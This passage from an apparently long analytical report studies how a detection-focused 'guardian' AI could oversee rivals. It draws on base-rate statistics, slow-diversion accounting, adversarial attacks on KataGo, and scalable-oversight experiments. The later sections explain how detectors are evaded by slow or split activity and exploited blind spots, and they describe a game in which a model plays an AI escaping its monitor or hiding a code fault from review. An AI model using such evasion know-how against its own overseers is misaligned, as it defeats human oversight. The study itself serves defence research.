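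The harm done by the defensive policy also has to be tolerable. Refusing offers for the rest of a game hurts two players. If violations are rare, a guardian that closed every data centre it could not explain would mostly hurt innocent owners. It might send inspectors instead, which does less harm but also deters less. A guardian that specialises in detection should be very well suited to making the comparisons, since they require good statistics but no understanding of the opponent's plan.

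### How deep people and programs reason

A shallow guardian would be at less risk if its rivals were usually shallow too. Albrecht and Stone report that in 2004 Camerer and colleagues fitted a model of nested reasoning to a large collection of human games and found an average depth of 1.5. This means that most people reason one or two steps into what the other player expects them to do.

But people can reason more deeply when they have a reason to. First-order theory of mind is reasoning about what someone else believes, and second-order is reasoning about what that person believes about one's own beliefs. *What Drives People's Choices in Turn-Taking Games, if not Game-Theoretic Rationality?* (2017) reports an experiment where people negotiated repeatedly with a program without knowing what it was. People used second-order reasoning much more often when the program used it than when the program's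 reasoning was shallower. They do not seem to start using it spontaneously, though support and training help. *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) reports that people usually reason at first order and go deeper when they recognise an intelligent opponent. A laboratory that had spent years preparing to deceive a guardian would presumably reason at well above the average depth of 1.5.

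Simulations suggest that the benefit of extra depth soon runs out. In *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (2013), de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij tested agents of different depths in competitive games. Albrecht and Stone report that these tests, in games such as rock-paper-scissors and negotiation, showed no significant benefit from levels deeper than 2. *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind* (2014), by the same researchers, reports a similar pattern in trading. First-order agents made better trades than agents without theory of mind, second-order agents did better still, and further levels added less and less.

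Rock-paper-scissors illustrates one reason why. Suppose that an opponent who does not model anyone keeps playing rock. One step of reasoning leads to paper, two steps lead to scissors, and three steps lead back to rock. Because there are only three moves, further steps just repeat earlier ones. Extra depth can even do harm. A player who thinks three steps ahead expects scissors and plays rock, which loses to an opponent who thought only one step ahead and played paper. The best depth is one more than the opponent's, so a good estimate of the opponent's depth can be worth more than another step of reasoning. However, a rival choosing how to organise a secret project has far more than three options, so these games may understate what depth is worth to it.

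Language models have shown both shallow reasoning and rapid improvement. In *K-Level Reasoning*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4, now several generations old, in a game where five players choose a number from 1 to 100 and the winner is closest to 80% of the average. With ordinary prompts, the model's measured strategic depth was 0.25. They then had it predict the other players' choices at a shallow level, use those predictions to make deeper ones, and choose its own number. With three levels, its depth rose to 1.89, almost the same as the 1.91 measured for newspaper readers who had played a similar game. In their main experiments, which used two levels, this method won 65% of rounds on average, compared with 16% for ordinary prompts.

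Zhang and colleagues added this depth through prompting alone. If a guardian's planning is limited to keep it safe, the people who run it, or the guardian itself, might therefore remove the limit just as easily. Rivals could also use the method to improve their own systems.

Strategic play also improved with model size in a small experiment by Natarajkumar, Ito and Hadfi, collected in *ToM4AI 2026*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026). They had four sizes of the Qwen 2.5 language model play a similar game, with numbers from 0 to 200 and a target of half the average. If every player reasons far enough, everyone chooses 0. The two smallest models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, never moved towards 0 over five rounds, even when the researchers asked them to reason step by step.

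*HARBOR* (2025) is closer to the simulations. It describes auctions among bidders built on language models. One bidder, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could predict what its rivals thought it believed, but it did not always earn more. The auctions became more aggressive when all the bidders modelled one another. The experiments also suggested that higher profits depend on accurate profiles of competitors' preferences. Better surveillance could help supply such profiles, although a competitor that knew it was being profiled would have a reason to mislead the profiler.

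### Why the two theories give different answers

Ben-Porath's theorems concern zero-sum games with known payoffs, where a maximin strategy guarantees even the weaker player a minimum payoff. They show how closely a machine without fresh randomness can approach that guarantee. The receiver in an ultimatum game has no such protection, because the sender can always offer nothing and leave the receiver with zero. Anything more depends on bargaining, and the deeper player can influence the split.

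One extra level of depth made a large difference in the game with two payoff tables, even though the game is zero-sum. The column player does not know the payoffs and tries to learn them from an opponent that wants to mislead it. Gan and colleagues found the same weakness in defenders who learn an attacker's preferences.

Even so, the column player did not have to lose 4 points a round. Suppose it thinks the first table has probability p. The left column then loses 4p points on average, and the middle column loses 4(1 − p). The right column loses at most 4p − 2 or 2 − 4p, whichever is positive. For any p, at least one of the three columns loses no more than 1 point on average. Alon and colleagues took the game from a 1992 chapter by Shmuel Zamir on repeated games with incomplete information. By the standard theory of such games, the column player can hold its average loss to about 1 point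 a round in a long game, however deep its opponent is. To do so, it must limit its losses under both tables at once instead of betting on whichever one the opponent's moves suggest. Over only 12 rounds, the guarantee would be somewhat weaker.

The theories also differ in how freely the weaker player can randomise. Ben-Porath's players may draw their machines at random from a huge set. The players in Alon and colleagues' tests usually choose whatever looks best given their beliefs, with a little random variation. A deeper opponent who can manipulate those beliefs can therefore predict most of what they do.

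A guardian would face both kinds of problem. Choosing which known site to inspect next is like odds and evens, so a rival that plans further ahead gains little. If a rival offers to open one laboratory in return for fewer visits elsewhere, the two are bargaining, and planning depth matters more. The guardian's designers could forbid such deals and have it make the extra visits. They have no equally simple rule for interpreting disguised evidence, such as the records of the supposed weather-forecasting centre.

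## Statistics of slow and distributed projects

A rival may not need to disguise its work if the traces are faint enough to pass for ordinary variation. Some statistical results about what can be inferred from faint traces apply to every detector, however intelligent.

### Rare violations and false alarms

Suppose that one site in 10 million is breaking the rules, and that the guardian's false-alarm rate is 1 in 10,000. Even if the guardian is certain to flag the guilty site, it will also flag about 1,000 innocent ones. Bayes' theorem gives the general rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

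odds that an alarm is real = odds of a violation before the alarm × (detection probability ÷ false-alarm rate)

Here the odds start at 1 to 10 million. The alarm multiplies them by 10,000, which leaves 1 to 1,000. The detection probability is already 100%, so it cannot be improved. To reach even odds, the guardian would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10 million.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this rule to software that detects intruders in computer networks. He imagined a small office network that logs 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. If the software catches every intrusion and has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, that figure drops to 58%. But if it catches every intrusion and the false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only 2% of alarms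 are real. Several of the detectors whose test results Axelsson reviewed had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high for such a network, although a few were close to acceptable.

He expected the problem to get worse, since faster computers produce more records and intrusions were unlikely to increase as quickly. Adding sensors could worsen the problem for a guardian in the same way, unless the new records help rule out innocent sites.

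A second check that wrongly flags only 1 innocent site in 1,000 would reduce the 1,000 false alarms to about one, but only if the two checks make independent mistakes. An aluminium smelter might trip one alarm for electricity use and another for waste heat, because the same furnace causes both. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that false alarms deserve as deep an analysis as real ones. An overseer that analysed its false alarms this way would soon learn that smelters can trip both alarms.

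People tolerate fewer false alarms than machines do. Axelsson found no experiments on computer security staff, but he took studies of industrial plants to suggest that most operators would stop trusting a device if half its alarms were false. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes rules for how long to wait before acting on a signal. Waiting lets evidence build up, but it helps the overseer less against a slow violator, who leaves fewer traces in the same time.

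### Why slowness helps a violator

Suppose somebody steals d kilograms of material a month from a stockpile. The overseer compares the stockpile with the books every month, and its measurements have a random error with standard deviation s. About two thirds of monthly errors are smaller than s.

A rival who steals d each month has taken nd after n months. The total error grows more slowly because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. If the monthly errors are independent, each with standard deviation s, their total has standard deviation s√n. The overseer can set off an alarm whenever the total shortfall exceeds 1.645 × s√n, which happens 5% of the time if nobody is stealing.

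For a thief to have only a 20% chance of setting off this alarm, the alarm level must be 0.842 standard deviations above the average shortfall that the theft produces. The total theft is therefore

nd = (1.645 − 0.842) × s√n ≈ 0.80 × s√n

With s = 1 kg, this comes to about 2.8 kg in 12 months and 5.6 kg in 48. The thief needs four times as long to steal twice as much, so the monthly rate halves. A thief who needs a fixed amount faces these chances of detection:

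| Months taken to steal 8 kg | Detection probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | nearly 100% |
| 6 | 95% |
| 12 | 75% |
| 24 | 50% |
| 48 | 31% |
| 99 | 20% |

The probability of an alarm can never fall below 5%, the rate at which stores set off false alarms. The same arithmetic applies to anything an overseer measures with random error, such as computing time diverted from a legitimate data centre.

A cleverer overseer could not improve on these figures with the same measurements. If the loss is steady and the errors follow a bell curve, the Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that no other test with the same false-alarm rate catches the thief more often. The total depends only on how much the thief has taken, not on when. An overseer who knew that the thefts came in bursts could do better by concentrating on the right months, but steady theft has no such months to concentrate on. Testing the total is therefore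 a maximin strategy, like the customs officer's fixed odds, and the overseer does not have to guess the thief's schedule.

If better instruments halve the overseer's monthly error to 0.5 kg, stealing 8 kg with a 20% chance of detection takes 33 years instead of about eight.

When violations are rare, the overseer has to tolerate larger losses to keep false alarms manageable. A false-alarm rate of 5% would mean 500,000 false alarms among 10 million sites. If the overseer lowers the rate to 1 in 10,000, the amount a thief can take in 12 months at the same 20% risk rises from 2.8 kg to about 10 kg.

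Errors that do not cancel out also help the thief. Suppose the scale has an unknown fault that shifts every monthly figure in the same direction, typically by 0.1 kg. After ten years, the random errors will typically add up to 11 kg and the fault to 12 kg. From then on, the fault matters more than the random errors, and the amount a thief can hide grows almost in proportion to time. Spreading the theft over a longer period then hardly reduces the amount the thief can take each month.

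### Testing as the evidence arrives

An overseer who waits four years to add up the shortfalls may get a correct answer too late. Sequential tests update the result with every new measurement. *The state of cumulative sum sequential changepoint testing 70 years after Page* (2024) reviews the best-known family of these tests, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for quality control. They are designed to raise an alarm soon after a process changes, without knowing in advance when it will change.

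In Page's test, the overseer keeps a running score. Every month it adds the shortfall, subtracts a fixed allowance, and resets the score to zero if the result is negative. An alarm sounds when the score reaches a set limit. Suppose the allowance is 0.5 kg, the limit is 4 kg, and the shortfalls over seven months are 0.9, −0.3, 1.4, 0.8, 1.6, 1.2 and 1.5 kg. The scores are then 0.4, 0, 0.9, 1.2, 2.3, 3.0 and 4.0, so the alarm sounds in the seventh month. No single month's shortfall was large enough to trigger an alarm at the 5% level.

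The reset prevents years of good behaviour from hiding a later theft. The allowance determines which thefts the test finds quickly, and the best choice is about half the monthly loss the overseer most wants to catch. A standard approximation gives these average waits for an alarm when the monthly error is 1 kg and a false alarm occurs about once in 28 years:

| Test designed for | Wait if 1 kg a month goes missing | Wait if 0.25 kg a month goes missing |
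|---|---|---|
| Losses of 1 kg a month | 8 months | 77 months |
| Losses of 0.25 kg a month | 11 months | 55 months |

An overseer can run both tests side by side and accept a few more false alarms. Even one false alarm per site every 28 years adds up to about 30,000 a month across 10 million sites.

### Accounting for plutonium

Nuclear inspectors have worked on this problem for decades. A reprocessing plant dissolves spent reactor fuel and separates out the plutonium, which can be used in bombs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, checks the plant's books by adding arrivals to the opening stock, then subtracting departures and the closing stock. It calls any difference "material unaccounted for".

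The IAEA aims to detect the loss of 8 kg of separated plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb, within a month. Nuclear material accountants distinguish abrupt diversion, in which somebody takes the material within one accounting period, from protracted diversion, in which somebody takes small amounts over many periods.

Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, recounts a 1990 critique by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Miller considered Japan's Rokkasho plant, designed to process 800 tonnes of fuel a year. Measurement errors at such plants were about 1% of the plutonium passing through, and operators drew up a full balance once a year. The IAEA calculated the smallest loss it could expect to detect as 3.29 times this error. For Rokkasho, Miller calculated that loss as 246 kg of plutonium, enough for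 more than 30 bombs.

The factor of 3.29 is twice 1.645. The first 1.645 sets a 5% false-alarm rate, and the second raises the detection probability to 95%. Miller's figure implies a standard deviation of about 75 kg, so a loss of 8 kg would set off the alarm about 6% of the time, compared with 5% for no loss.

Much of the difficulty comes from the size of the plant. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) describes a small German plant at Karlsruhe that produced around 300 kg of plutonium a year. With a 1% error, the same formula gives a detectable loss of about 10 kg for that plant, close to the IAEA's goal.

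James Lovett, a former IAEA official, was more hopeful the same year in the American Physical Society's *Physics and Society* (1990). He agreed that existing safeguards were not effective but thought they could be. He believed operators could reduce the error to about 0.3%, which would lower the smallest detectable loss to 75 kg even with one balance a year. He also wanted near-real-time accounting, which estimates the plutonium inside the plant every few days from the volume and concentration of liquid in its storage tanks. This would give statisticians 40 to 50 balances to examine with Page's test. Lovett cited an estimate that, even with a 1% error, such a system could detect a loss of 18 kg in a week or 24 kg spread over a year. With an error of 0.3%, he thought it could detect a loss of 8 kg.

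The same 1% error could give 246 kg in one calculation and 24 kg in another, probably because the calculation with the lower figure compares the plant with its own past. More frequent balances cannot explain the difference by themselves. Each week's closing stock is the next week's opening stock, so when the accountants add up a year of weekly balances, all the measurements in between cancel and leave only the annual balance. As Lovett describes it, Page's test shows whether the material unaccounted for has begun to build up at a different rate. A constant measurement fault does not change that rate, so it does not affect the test. But a steady theft that began when the plant opened would not change the rate either, so the overseer needs a period of operation that it knows to be free of theft, or some independent way to measure the fault.

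Later evidence favours Miller. According to Lyman, the IAEA still expected a 1% error at reprocessing plants in 2001. A full inventory takes about a week, too long to repeat weekly, so near-real-time accounting has to estimate the material inside the equipment. The *Near Real Time Material Accountancy Technical Status Report* (1983) had already warned that plutonium in the solvent-extraction system, where the chemical separation takes place, did not seem directly measurable. Jones (2020), in *Can Bulk Nuclear Fuel Facilities Be Effectively Safeguarded?*, still puts the accuracy of many IAEA measurements at no better than about 1%. Lyman and Jones are sceptical of safeguards at these plants, but specialists trying to improve those safeguards have reached a similar view. Frey, Bakel and colleagues, in *A dissolver diversion scenario illustrating the value of process monitoring*, conclude that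 plants like Rokkasho have a low probability of detecting an 8 kg loss even with the most optimistic near-real-time methods.

Lyman's cases also show that the errors do not simply cancel. By 2003, the reprocessing plant at Tokai in Japan had measured 206 kg less plutonium than it should have received since 1977, nearly 3% of the total. Independent errors would have shrunk to a tiny percentage of the total over 25 years. Japan later attributed 147 kg of the gap to waste and radioactive decay.

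At a fuel factory on the same site, plutonium powder stuck to the equipment, and by 1994 the material unaccounted for had reached about 69 kg. The instrument for measuring the powder in place had an uncertainty of about 15%, or 10 kg, so the IAEA could not rule out the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb. After the dispute became public, the operator agreed to remove and clean the equipment at a cost of $100 million. Analyzing the existing records could not have replaced measuring the powder directly.

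In 2005, safeguards staff at the Thorp plant in Britain noticed a discrepancy caused by a pipe that had been leaking for eight months. The leaked liquid contained about 190 kg of plutonium, and nobody had tried to hide the leak. In 2001, the plant's operator and European inspectors had described its near-real-time accounting as fully operational, but after the leak the operator said its accounts were not designed to track material so quickly. The loss was large enough to show up in the accounts, so the problem seems to have been mainly a failure to use the records promptly.

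Inspectors can also use evidence other than the balance. At Karlsruhe, they copied readings from chart recorders on 25 tanks and used them several times to resolve discrepancies. Each reading was weak evidence by itself, but the full set was much harder to explain away. Ehinger and Johnson point out that an operator would have had to work very hard to falsify so many recorders consistently.

### Projects split across many sites

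Signals from different places combine much as signals from different months do. Suppose k sites each produce a signal of average size d, with independent noise of standard deviation s. The combined signal is kd and the combined noise is s√k, so the signal-to-noise ratio is √k times that of one site.

The twenty institutes from the earlier example, which each do a small part of a forbidden project, might be among 1,000 similar institutes. Each of the twenty has a signal of 0.80 standard deviations, which gives a 20% detection probability at a 5% false-alarm rate. If the guardian tests the institutes separately, it will flag about four of the twenty and 49 innocent ones.

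With only 53 alarms, inspectors could check every one, and the chance that at least one came from a participating site is about 99%. Dividing a project among many sites therefore gives an overseer many chances to find part of it. The division protects the project only if there are too many alarms to follow up, as there would be among 10 million sites, or if an inspector who sees one part finds nothing wrong with it.

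If the guardian knows which twenty institutes belong together, it can pool their signals. The combined signal is then 3.6 standard deviations, and the detection probability rises from 20% to 97%. The grouping does not have to be exact. If the pool includes all twenty participants and some innocent institutes, the results are as follows:

| Institutes in the pool | Combined signal, in standard deviations | Detection probability |
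|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.6 | 97% |
| 40 | 2.5 | 81% |
| 100 | 1.6 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 13% |

The guardian cannot solve the problem by testing every possible group. There are about 3 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose twenty institutes from 1,000, and many innocent groups will look guilty by chance. Even if all 1,000 institutes were innocent, the twenty with the highest readings would have a combined signal of about 11 standard deviations, three times as strong as the real conspiracy's.

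A shortlist makes the search practical. If the guardian has ten candidate groups, one of which is right, it can hold the overall false-alarm rate at 5% and detect the project 85% of the time. With the same measurements, the probability of detection falls to 38% for 1,000 candidates and 4% for a million.

Pooling also requires the noise at each institute to be independent of the noise at the others. A heatwave raises electricity use at every institute that runs air conditioning, so twenty high readings in July may mean very little. The guardian can correct for this by comparing the suspected group with other institutes in the same weather, which requires good statistics but no insight into the rival's plans.

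### What a better planner could add

An overseer that misses a slow theft from one store has failed at detection, because a first-rate strategist would do no better than somebody who adds up the same shortfalls correctly. Measurement error limits what the overseer can detect, and the overseer can raise that limit only with better instruments, a trustworthy baseline or a different kind of evidence. Poor planning would therefore not disadvantage a detection-specialised guardian here.

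A strategist could do much better with the twenty institutes. Knowing that the forbidden project needs a certain combination of specialists, equipment and software, the strategist might look for institutes that together have all of it. That could reduce a million candidate groups to ten. Shared owners, payments and staff movements might point to the same group, and a system with superhuman pattern recognition could probably find many such links without understanding the plan. If the participants left no recorded links and their work had no recognisable common purpose, the strategist couldn't find them either, and the guardian would need more sensors.

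Designers could also prepare the shortlist in advance by listing the ways to divide up every kind of forbidden project they can think of. The guardian would then need its own strategic insight only for projects its designers had not imagined.

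## Experiments with superhuman game programs

Game programs are far better than people at one narrow task and can do nothing else, so they are the closest existing analogue to a guardian AI specialised in detection. Experiments with the board game Go show that such a skilled program can still have weaknesses that a much weaker opponent can exploit. Experiments with poker and Stratego, where players hide information from each other, show how much of a program's planning designers can do in advance, even against opponents who bluff.

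### A poor player that beat a superhuman one

In Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then looks ahead from the most promising moves. The number of positions KataGo examines before each move roughly measures how much it plans.

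In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs specifically to beat KataGo. Each adversary began with a random network and played against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no other special powers and could make only legal moves.

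The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule to KataGo to block this attack, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. They trained a second adversary against the patched program, using about 14% of KataGo's training computation. It won 97% of games against the unpatched KataGo examining 4,096 positions per move. At that setting, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Even when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer, the adversary won 72% of 50 games.

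Yet amateurs could beat this adversary. It won against KataGo by steering the game into positions that KataGo's network misjudged, not by planning further ahead. It examined only 600 positions per move and gained nothing from examining more. For most of a typical game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often detected the danger only one move before the decisive loss.

It was therefore KataGo's pattern recognition that failed, the skill a guardian specialised in detection would depend on most. Extra planning made KataGo harder to beat, but attacks could still succeed.

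People could exploit the same weakness. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The expert won even after giving the program a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players used the method against four more Go programs. Enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before, so years of ordinary use are poor evidence that a detector has no such gaps.

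### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions that arise during the attack. By May 2023, the original adversary almost never won. Wang and colleagues then gave the adversary about 50% more training, this time against the updated program, and the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. One was the developers' own method, which by then had run for much longer. In another, the researchers alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The last defence was a new Go program with a different type of network, in case the original type was to blame. They then trained new adversaries against each program:

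| Defence | Positions examined per move | Games the new adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from attack positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| The same version, different adversary | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice from attack positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same program, different adversary | 512 | 81% |
| The same program and adversary as in the row above | 4,096 | 4% |
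| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

Each round of training usually protected KataGo against the adversaries it had already faced. But new adversaries could still beat it with variations of the attack so slight that a person would find them no harder to defend against. KataGo seems to have learned to resist particular versions of the attack without learning what they had in common. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is partly responsible, because training only against its own style of play gives a program little incentive to explore others.

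The defences did increase the computation needed for attacks. The 4% in the table comes from an adversary that stopped improving after a long training run. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. A defender can therefore repair a known weakness with relatively little computation, but has to find it before a rival does. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a much larger collection of attacks and looking for faster ways to produce them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for situations in which game-playing programs fail and doesn't require training an adversary first. Designers could use tools like this to test a guardian before a rival does.

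### How arithmetic can replace mind-reading

In poker, a player can bluff by betting heavily on a bad hand, hoping the other player will fold. A good player can respond to a bet without deciding whether it is a bluff, and so without having to read the opponent's mind.

Suppose the pot holds $100 and Ann bets another $100. Ben must either pay $100 to compare hands or give up the pot. If Ben pays exactly half the time, a bluff wins Ann $100 half the time and loses her $100 the other half. She gains nothing on average from bluffing, however well she understands Ben, and Ben never has to judge whether she is bluffing. Ann can protect herself similarly by bluffing on one bet in three. Ben then wins $200 a third of the time he pays and loses $100 the other two thirds, so on average paying is no better for him than giving up.

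A guardian could handle claims like that of the supposed weather-forecasting centre by checking a fixed share of them at random, without trying to work out which owners were lying. As in the inspection games, the share has to rise with what the rival stands to gain.

Heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player version of poker, has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, too many to solve by hand. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* describes how their program Libratus prepared for it. They first simplified the game by treating similar hands, and bets of similar size, as the same. Libratus then repeatedly played this simpler game against itself. After each game, it compared what every available action would have earned with what its current strategy earned on average, and made the actions that would have done better more likely in future games. Over many games, its average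 strategy approached one that no opponent could exploit. Brown and Sandholm call the resulting strategy the blueprint.

Early in a hand, Libratus looked up the situation in the blueprint and chose an action at random according to the stored probabilities. It bluffed at the right rate without modeling its opponent. Brown and Sandholm chose not to have it exploit its opponents' mistakes, because a player who adjusts to exploit someone else usually becomes exploitable. In 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands against four leading professionals and beat each of them.

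### Stratego without looking ahead

Stratego has far more hidden information than poker. Each player arranges 40 pieces of different strengths and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A piece's strength stays hidden until it meets an enemy piece. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) puts the number of possible starting arrangements for the two players at 10⁶⁶, too many for the methods that worked in poker. The paper's program, DeepNash, does all of its planning during training.

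Ordinary self-play can go round in circles in a game like this. In odds and evens, if the matcher usually shows 0, the dodger learns to show 1. The matcher then learns to show 1, the dodger switches back to 0, and neither settles down. DeepNash's training method prevents this in three steps:

1. Give each player a reference strategy, and change the scores so that a player loses points for departing from it and gains points when the opponent departs from theirs.
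2. Let both players improve against each other in this altered game until their strategies stop changing.
3. Make those strategies the new references, and repeat.

Perolat and colleagues demonstrate the method on matching pennies, which is odds and evens played with coins. Both players start by showing heads 99.9% of the time. The first round of results is theirs, and the later ones follow from the same formula:

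| | Matcher shows heads | Dodger shows heads |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| After one round | 90% | 26% |
| After two rounds | 47% | 39% |
| After three rounds | 48% | 50% |
| After four rounds | 50% | 50% |

Both players end up tossing a fair coin, which is the maximin strategy. Neither has to know this in advance or reason about the other's thoughts.

In Stratego, DeepNash uses a neural network instead of a table. During a match, the network receives the positions of all the pieces, what each side has revealed, and the last 40 moves. It gives each legal move a probability, and DeepNash picks a move at random according to those probabilities. A short list of checks removes obvious mistakes. DeepNash can choose moves without simulating what might happen next or estimating what the opponent is hiding, because the probabilities already reflect how each choice turned out in billions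 of practice games. If a bluff worked too often in those games, the opposing side learned to challenge it, and the bluff became less effective and less common.

The resulting play looks like planning. DeepNash once chased a strong enemy piece with a weak one, as if the weak piece were its strongest, and the opponent lost a valuable piece trying to stop it. In another game it did not take a piece it could have captured, probably because doing so would have revealed one of its own best pieces. It won 42 of 50 ranked games against people on the Gravon website and reached third place.

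*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to discount DeepNash's record on Gravon. Most strong players had left Gravon by then, and those who remained did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, but it lost most of its games against the highest-ranked players who tried it.

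Their own program, Ataraxos, played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly. Training cost less than $8,000. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, June 2026) reports a similar success in a faster strategy game with hidden information. After a week of plain self-play on four graphics processors, the program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

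### What planning during play adds

Unlike DeepNash, Ataraxos looks ahead. Before each move, it generates several possible arrangements of the hidden pieces and plays out its options under each, using its own network to move for both sides. It then shifts the network's probabilities slightly towards the moves that did best. This search raised its playing strength by 123 Elo points, a gap that normally means winning about two games in three.

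The network was strong even without search. In Barrage, a shorter form of Stratego with eight pieces a side, the network alone won 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players. It beat Niemeijer, the highest-ranked, by 26 wins to 21. With search it beat him by 31 to 14, even though he'd had 50 games to study its style.

Libratus depended more on planning during play. Its precomputed blueprint strategy was about as strong as the best earlier poker program, and Libratus clearly beat that program only when it also calculated a more detailed strategy in the later part of each hand. These calculations mattered most when an opponent made a bet that the blueprint did not include. Brown and Sandholm tested this in a small version of poker by measuring how much a perfect opponent could win. If the program treated such a bet as the nearest one in its blueprint, the opponent could win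 over 12 times as much as when the program calculated a new response.

Planning can also make a program worse. An older method of planning during play assumes that the opponent will follow the blueprint too, and an opponent can exploit this by doing something else. In one of Brown and Sandholm's test games, a perfect opponent could win almost ten times as much against this method as against a program that didn't plan at all. Libratus avoided the problem by accepting a new plan only if it left the opponent roughly no better off than the blueprint did, whatever cards the opponent held. Sokota and colleagues found a similar problem in Stratego. Ataraxos became much weaker than its network alone when they let the search depart freely from the network's strategy, because the search had optimised its moves against an imaginary opponent who played just like itself.

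Giving a guardian a little planning ability as a compromise could make it easier to exploit than one that follows a prepared strategy, if it plans against a poor model of its rival. A guardian that plans at all should have a prepared strategy to fall back on and a strict limit on how far it may depart from that strategy.

Libratus also improved without planning more during play. Every night of the 2017 match, it identified the bets missing from its blueprint that the professionals had used most, and calculated responses to add. A guardian's designers could do the same with new kinds of suspicious behaviour, though the guardian would remain a poor planner. However, Libratus could lose some hands before each repair and still win the match, while a guardian might not survive its first mistake.

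### From games to a guardian

The hidden-information games show that a system can handle deception without planning at the moment of decision or modelling the deceiver's mind. But all these programs practised in a perfect copy of the game. Sokota and colleagues limit their claims to problems for which people can build fast, accurate simulators. Ataraxos needed 163 million practice games, and DeepNash about 5.5 billion. Nobody has records of even a hundred secret attempts to build dangerous AI, so a guardian would have to practise on invented ones. Its strategy might be almost impossible to exploit in the simulator and still fail against a project the simulator didn't include.

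Games also have complete lists of legal moves. Libratus could calculate a response even to an unexpected poker bet, because a bet is only a number and the rules define its effect. A guardian's rivals are not limited to a known list of moves. They can bribe an official or invent a way to train AI on equipment that no sensor monitors. In self-play, a program can also always see afterwards what its opponent was hiding, which is how Ataraxos learned to guess hidden pieces. By contrast, a guardian often never learns whether a site it left alone was innocent.

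The Go results may carry over more easily, because they needed only a fixed detector and an opponent able to practise against it. The Stratego programs have not passed as hard a test. Niemeijer had 20 games to find a weakness in Ataraxos, while the adversaries that beat KataGo could practise against a copy of it for as long as their makers could pay for the computers. Perolat and colleagues acknowledge that the best reply to a Stratego program is intractable to calculate, so a good record against people does not establish how close its strategy is to unexploitable.

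A rival that could not obtain a copy of the guardian would have to practice on the guardian itself, and each failed attempt might raise an alarm. The guardian's owners could therefore publish its odds of inspection, as in the inspection games, but should keep secret the network that decides what looks suspicious. Secrecy would not be complete protection, because an attack developed against one system can sometimes work against another. The adversary trained only against KataGo also won 6% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two Go programs it had never played before. Even these low win rates would be serious for an overseer that must not miss a single violation.

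## Experiments with weaker overseers and stronger opponents

KataGo can play only Go, but language models can play many games, and some are much more capable than others. Researchers can therefore have a weak model oversee a stronger one and count how often the weak one succeeds. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) did this with 14 language models in four games. Nearly every model played both as a guard and as the opponent the guard had to stop.

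### Four games and two ratings

In Mafia, five villagers (the guards) try to identify one secret Mafia member. The Mafia member eliminates a player each night, and each day everyone talks and then votes somebody out. In Debate, two opponents argue for different answers to a question over three rounds, and the guard, as judge, picks one.

In the code game, the opponent hides a fault in a working program. The opponent wins if the program still passes its normal tests, fails on an input the opponent chose, and gets past the guard's review. In Wargames, the opponent plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, and the guard plays the company's monitor. Each chooses five actions a month for five months, and a third model narrates the results and decides whether the AI escaped.

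Engels and colleagues gave each model two ratings per game, one as guard and one as opponent. They used the Elo system from chess, which predicts results from the difference between two ratings:

guard's chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − guard's rating) ÷ 400))

If the opponent is 400 points ahead, the power of ten is 10¹, and the guard's chance is 1/11, or about 9%. Other gaps give these results:

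| Guard's rating compared with the opponent's | Guard's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 400 points lower | 9% |
| 200 points lower | 24% |
| Equal | 50% |
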